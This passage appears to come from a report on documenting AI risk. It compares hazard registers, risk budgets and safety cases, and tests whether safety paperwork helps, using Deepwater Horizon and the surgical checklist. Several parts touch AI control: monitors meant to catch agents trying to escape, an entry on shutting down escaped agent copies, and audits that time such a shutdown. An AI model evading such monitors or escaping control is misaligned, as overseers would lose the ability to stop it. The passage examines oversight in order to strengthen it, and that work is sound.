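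Assessors can look for shared causes by examining pairs of features, such as knowledge of hacking combined with access to a network. Ten groups of features make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest covering the larger combinations by collecting known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

They also list ways that harm spreads, including correlation between copies of a model and "accrual", the build-up of a small chance over time. However, their recommended procedure for a standard assessment covers the pairs but omits this list. They acknowledge that the field still needs methods for modelling failures shared by several AI systems, and that their own approach can't fully deal with unknown hazards. The workbook is therefore good at tracing one system's risks but leaves much of the shared-cause problem unsolved.

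### Indicators and a risk budget

Campos and colleagues, from SaferAI, propose that a developer first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will create in total over a given period, and then divide this budget among its models' abilities. This addresses the ten entries of 1%, because the developer would have to fit each new risk into the remaining budget.

Aviation regulators have similarly divided an overall risk limit among individual failures. They allowed about one catastrophic accident from system failures in ten million flight hours, assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The figure of 100 was rough, but using it meant that each limit took account of the other possible failures.

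The developer then links the budget to two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, tracks danger, while a key control indicator, such as how hard the model would be to steal, tracks safeguards. In one fictional example, a model that solves 60% of the problems in Cybench, a hacking test, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. If the developer can't reach that level, it must stop development until it can. Developers should also watch for outside changes, such as criminals using AI more, which could raise several risks at once.

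Campos and colleagues say that current methods make it difficult to establish how much risk a given test score, such as 60%, corresponds to. A control indicator may also summarise several safeguards in one number, which can hide weaknesses they share. The risk register that Campos and colleagues suggest has fields for the owner, indicators and planned action, but none for causes shared with other entries. It records the risk level of the riskiest model, so a company running five equally dangerous models would record the risk from only one of them.

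### Safety cases

A safety case connects the entries through an argument. Suppose a developer's entries for five hazards all rely on the claim that its monitor catches agents trying to escape. A register may repeat this claim five times in slightly different words, while a well-organised safety case states it once and lets a reviewer see everything that depends on it.

Wisakanto and colleagues object that one false claim can invalidate a whole safety case. That is a real weakness, but the same false claim would make the five entries just as wrong, and the error would be harder to find. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that a developer may define the conditions of use so narrowly that awkward hazards fall outside the argument. This second problem is probably more serious for an AI agent that can use new tools and navigate a network on its own.

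The safety engineers Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI researchers have adopted the method. Most of this AI work focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas established industries build the argument, like the hazard log, over the system's whole life. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence. Before training a model, an AI developer working this way would consider the danger of using a design whose reasoning people can't read.

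Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals for a separate safety case for each stage, such as the first phase of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. Dividing the argument this way would recreate the problem of separate entries. In one published example, they found evidence placed directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyber attack, with no argument connecting the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision, as arguably happened with Nimrod.

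Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Their reply is persuasive for a case begun before training, but Greenblatt's complaint is fair if a team starts writing a week before release. Whenever it is written, a safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has identified, so the developer still needs people looking for others.

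## Whether completed paperwork makes anyone safer

A developer can fill in every field of a hazard register without changing how it runs its AI agents. Several researchers have argued that this kind of paperwork is common, and that forms can replace the safety they describe. The 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill is a good test of their arguments. Surgeons have also tested a form directly by counting deaths before and after hospitals adopted it.

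### Three accounts of hollow paperwork

In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that promise more than anyone can deliver and so can't guide people in an emergency. In one Alaskan example, the oil industry planned to recover 62.5% of a 4,000-barrel spill, with skimmers collecting 1,000 barrels at sea and crews recovering another 1,500 from the shore. Clarke would consider 20% a success, and he argues that nobody has achieved even that on open water. The planners had taken assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can work, and applied them to large ones.

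Guillén (2001), reviewing Clarke's book *Mission Improbable*, explains how the plans Clarke calls "fantasy documents" make an unknown danger look like an acceptable risk. Electricity companies, for example, modelled their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters, which they deal with regularly. The plans can mislead without anyone intending it, because they grow out of conflicts among companies, regulators, courts and protesters. Guillén complains that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents do nothing or add to the danger. He suspects they add to it, since people who trust a plan may work less hard to prevent the accident.

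In *The Risk Management of Everything*, the accounting professor Michael Power (2004) separates primary risk, the harm itself, from secondary risk, the damage to whoever might be blamed for it. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are wrong, and the secondary risk is losing money or reputation over them. It is rational for each professional to protect themselves, but doing so produces records that contain little information. Power's example is the university reference, which became so bland that employers hired consultants to check applicants instead.

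Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish safety work, which is activity whose main purpose is managing safety, from the safety of work, which is the prevention of injury. In a metal workshop, writing a risk assessment is safety work, while fitting panels with rolled edges improves the safety of work. Because the safety of work is very hard to measure, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead. Rae and Provan don't conclude that organisations should stop doing this, since a company that can't convince others it is doing enough may be unable to operate.

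In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, Provan and Rae (2020) told Australian inspectors about one company with a 26-page instruction for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product, and another whose field workers said they reported only what they couldn't hide. In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) found that safety professionals often couldn't state the objective of their own tasks.

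Each account predicts something that an outsider could look for.

| Account | What an observer should find |
|---|---|
| Clarke | Promised results that nobody has achieved, assumptions borrowed from smaller accidents, and no realistic tests |
| Power | Standard, defensive wording, with most effort going into entries that could attract blame |
| Rae and Provan | Managers who count completed forms but can't name a decision that a form changed |

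A form that regularly stops work or changes a design would count against all three.

### What BP filed before Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. About 4.1 million barrels of oil from the well reached the Gulf, according to *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress (Alexander, 2011).

The oil company BP had sent its *Initial Exploration Plan* (2009) for the well to the regulator, the Minerals Management Service, in February 2009. The worst case in the plan was a blowout releasing 162,000 barrels a day, more than twice the actual peak flow of about 62,000. BP certified that it could respond to the worst case "to the maximum extent practicable". But it left out a blowout scenario and any discussion of how it would respond, noting each time that the regulator didn't require it. BP also called a spill unlikely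 and expected no significant harm to beaches.

BP also placed the well within ten miles of the coast in one sentence, 48 or 49 miles away in others, and about 190 miles away in two more. The regulator approved the plan six weeks after receiving it. Someone had evidently studied the geology, because the regulator warned of shallow gas in its approval letter.

The regulator's reviews had gaps too. It exempted the plan from a detailed environmental review under a categorical exclusion, which covers types of project an agency has already judged to have no significant effect. A 2008 notice had removed the requirement for plans like BP's to include a blowout scenario. Alexander points out that the same plan would have needed both the review and the scenario in the Arctic. An earlier study of the whole leasing programme had assumed that a large platform spill would be 1,500 barrels. At its peak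 rate, BP's well released that much in about 35 minutes. The law also gave the regulator only 30 days to decide on a completed plan, although the regulator managed longer reviews in other regions under the same deadline.

BP's certificate relied on a separate spill response plan for the whole Gulf. Mother Jones (2010) reported that the June 2009 edition had 583 pages and considered the effects of a spill on walruses, sea otters and other animals that don't live there. The campaign group PEER found nothing in the plan about coping with a deepwater blowout (*Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*). One small Texas subcontractor had written the plans of five oil companies, according to a news report excerpted by SEJ, an association of environmental journalists. Three of the five plans listed the phone number of an expert who had died in 2005.

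### How well the three accounts explain it

Clarke's account fits best. While the oil was still flowing, he predicted that the clean-up would recover less than 20% of it from open water. Government scientists later estimated that skimmers had collected about 3% and burning had removed about 5%. Engineers captured roughly another 16% at the well, mostly with equipment they adapted during the emergency.

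The evidence for Power's argument is weaker. Five companies used the same reassuring wording, as he would expect, but copying a plan is also less work than writing one, so the resemblance doesn't show that anyone was worried about blame.

Rae and Provan's distinction helps explain what happened on the day of the explosion. Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were aboard to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That was a real achievement, but it was very weak evidence about the pressure in the well. The crew regularly practised leaving the rig in a fire. These drills probably saved lives, according to *Contingency Planning*, and 115 people survived. But there appear to have been no full-scale tests of the plans for a worst-case spill.

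All three accounts warn mainly about too much paperwork, but some of the trouble here came from too little. Hours before the explosion, the crew tested whether the well was sealed. The pressure reading showed that it wasn't, but they convinced themselves that it was. The presidential commission on the spill found that the crew had no standard procedure for interpreting the test. A single page stating which reading meant "stop" might have been more useful to them than the 583 pages about wildlife and equipment.

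According to a summary by ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium, the commission concluded in January 2011 that the spill was foreseeable and preventable, and that neither industry nor government was prepared to contain a deepwater blowout. The trade magazine ISHN reports that co-chair William Reilly called the disaster almost inevitable after "years of industry and government complacency". The commission wanted drilling companies to produce something like the safety cases used in the North Sea, and did not recommend less documentation.

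### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is one page with 19 items. The team goes through it at three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and introduce themselves by name.

Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published the first large test of the surgical safety checklist in 2009, comparing patients before and after eight hospitals adopted it. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues made a similar comparison in Ontario, which had required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one.

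| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Introduction | Volunteers, with local teams and training | Provincial reporting requirement |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Death rate | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complication rate | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |

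Deaths fell by nearly half in the first study and by about 8% in Ontario, where the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about a fifth to a slight rise. A halving there is therefore very unlikely, though the checklist may still have helped.

The surgeon Lucian Leape argued that Ontario's staff probably hadn't really used the surgical checklist. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but Urbach's team didn't watch any operations. Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five English hospitals and published the results in 2013. Staff attempted the check before the first cut in 87% of operations, but shared all the required information in just over half of those attempts. They attempted the final check in 9% of operations.

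Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of dying to begin with, so a checklist could prevent fewer deaths. Even in the 2009 study, deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could also be due to chance.

The first study may have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, and staff who know researchers are collecting data may take more care. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%, which seems a small change to have halved the death rate.

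Later studies suggest a real but less dramatic effect. In Norway, Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order at two hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, with no clear change in overall deaths. In South Carolina, the death rate fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, and rose slightly at the others. Hospitals that volunteer may have been improving anyway, but together these results make it hard to argue that the checklist has no effect.

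### What separates a used form from a filed one

The timing of the surgical checklist matters because a nurse who discovers that nobody has given the antibiotic can speak up while the surgeon can still wait. The same question on a form completed that evening would only record the mistake. The nurse also needs the authority to delay the operation. Clarke writes that a BP official on the Deepwater Horizon overruled objections to a risky procedure, so noticing the danger wasn't enough.

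A useful form also requires promises specific enough to be broken. Any response, however feeble, could satisfy BP's promise to respond "to the maximum extent practicable". A promise to stop the flow within ten days would have forced someone to ask what equipment that required and whether it existed.

Someone then has to compare the answers with what people do, as the observers did in England. Someone also has to update the form when the work changes, or it will contain outdated details, such as a dead man's phone number.

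### Whether AI records meet these conditions

Senior people responsible for safety records at AI companies can stop work. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and can hold back a release. OpenAI's early pause of some work on Astra suggests that thresholds have some practical effect.

The public knows much less about whether an engineer who sees something alarming at night can halt a training run. California protects whistleblowers but doesn't give them the power to stop a run. The automatic pause that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face break-in is closer to the surgical pause, and it doesn't depend on a junior employee's courage.

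Outside checking is partial, even by reviewers such as METR that have had unusual access. For most AI records, outsiders are like the Ontario researchers, who knew what compliance had been reported but hadn't watched the operations.

Records about individual models are reasonably current. Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after releasing Claude Opus 5.5. Documents that are updated more slowly, such as Britain's analysis of chronic risks, are a bigger problem. A developer can also make an entry like LOC-01 outdated in an afternoon by giving the agent new tools or passwords. Developers have rewritten the commitments behind their thresholds, so even a current entry may not mean what it did a year earlier.

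The three accounts apply to AI records to different degrees. Undefined words such as "severe" in company frameworks fit Power's prediction, while Anthropic's published list of weaknesses in its own argument counts against it. Clarke's warning about borrowed assumptions applies mainly to governments. Officials who adapt a plan for human hackers to an escaped AI agent are doing what the oil industry did when it based plans for large spills on small ones, and only a realistic exercise would show whether the plan works. Rae and Provan's prediction would be easy to test if every register had a field for the last decision each entry changed. If most of those fields were blank after a year, that would suggest the register rarely affected the company's decisions.

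### Why a poor record may be better than none

History gives defenders of formal records some support. HSSIB, which investigates safety in England's health service, credits large reductions in harm in aviation, nuclear power and rail to formal safety management that regulators made compulsory. Organisations in those industries had to write down their hazards and name someone responsible, and they became much safer. They also got better equipment and training over the same period, so the improvement can't all be due to the paperwork.

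Even a bad record makes an organization much easier to hold to account. After Challenger and Nimrod, investigators could use the records to show which problems staff had closed too early or left open. BP had estimated that a blowout could release 162,000 barrels a day, which made it hard to claim that nobody could have imagined a large one. California can fine a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk only if the developer has made a statement.

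This reply is convincing about blame after an accident but less so about prevention. The regulator had a public copy of BP's exploration plan in March 2009, more than a year before the explosion, and anyone who read it could have found the contradictory distances to shore. A poor record can also do harm before an accident by reassuring people who would otherwise have asked questions.

Auditors could reduce that danger by choosing a few entries at random and asking for a demonstration. If LOC-01 lists a way to shut down escaped copies of an agent, the auditor could have the developer place a harmless test program on a rented server and time how long staff take to find it and switch it off. The entry would then include the date and result, even if staff failed.
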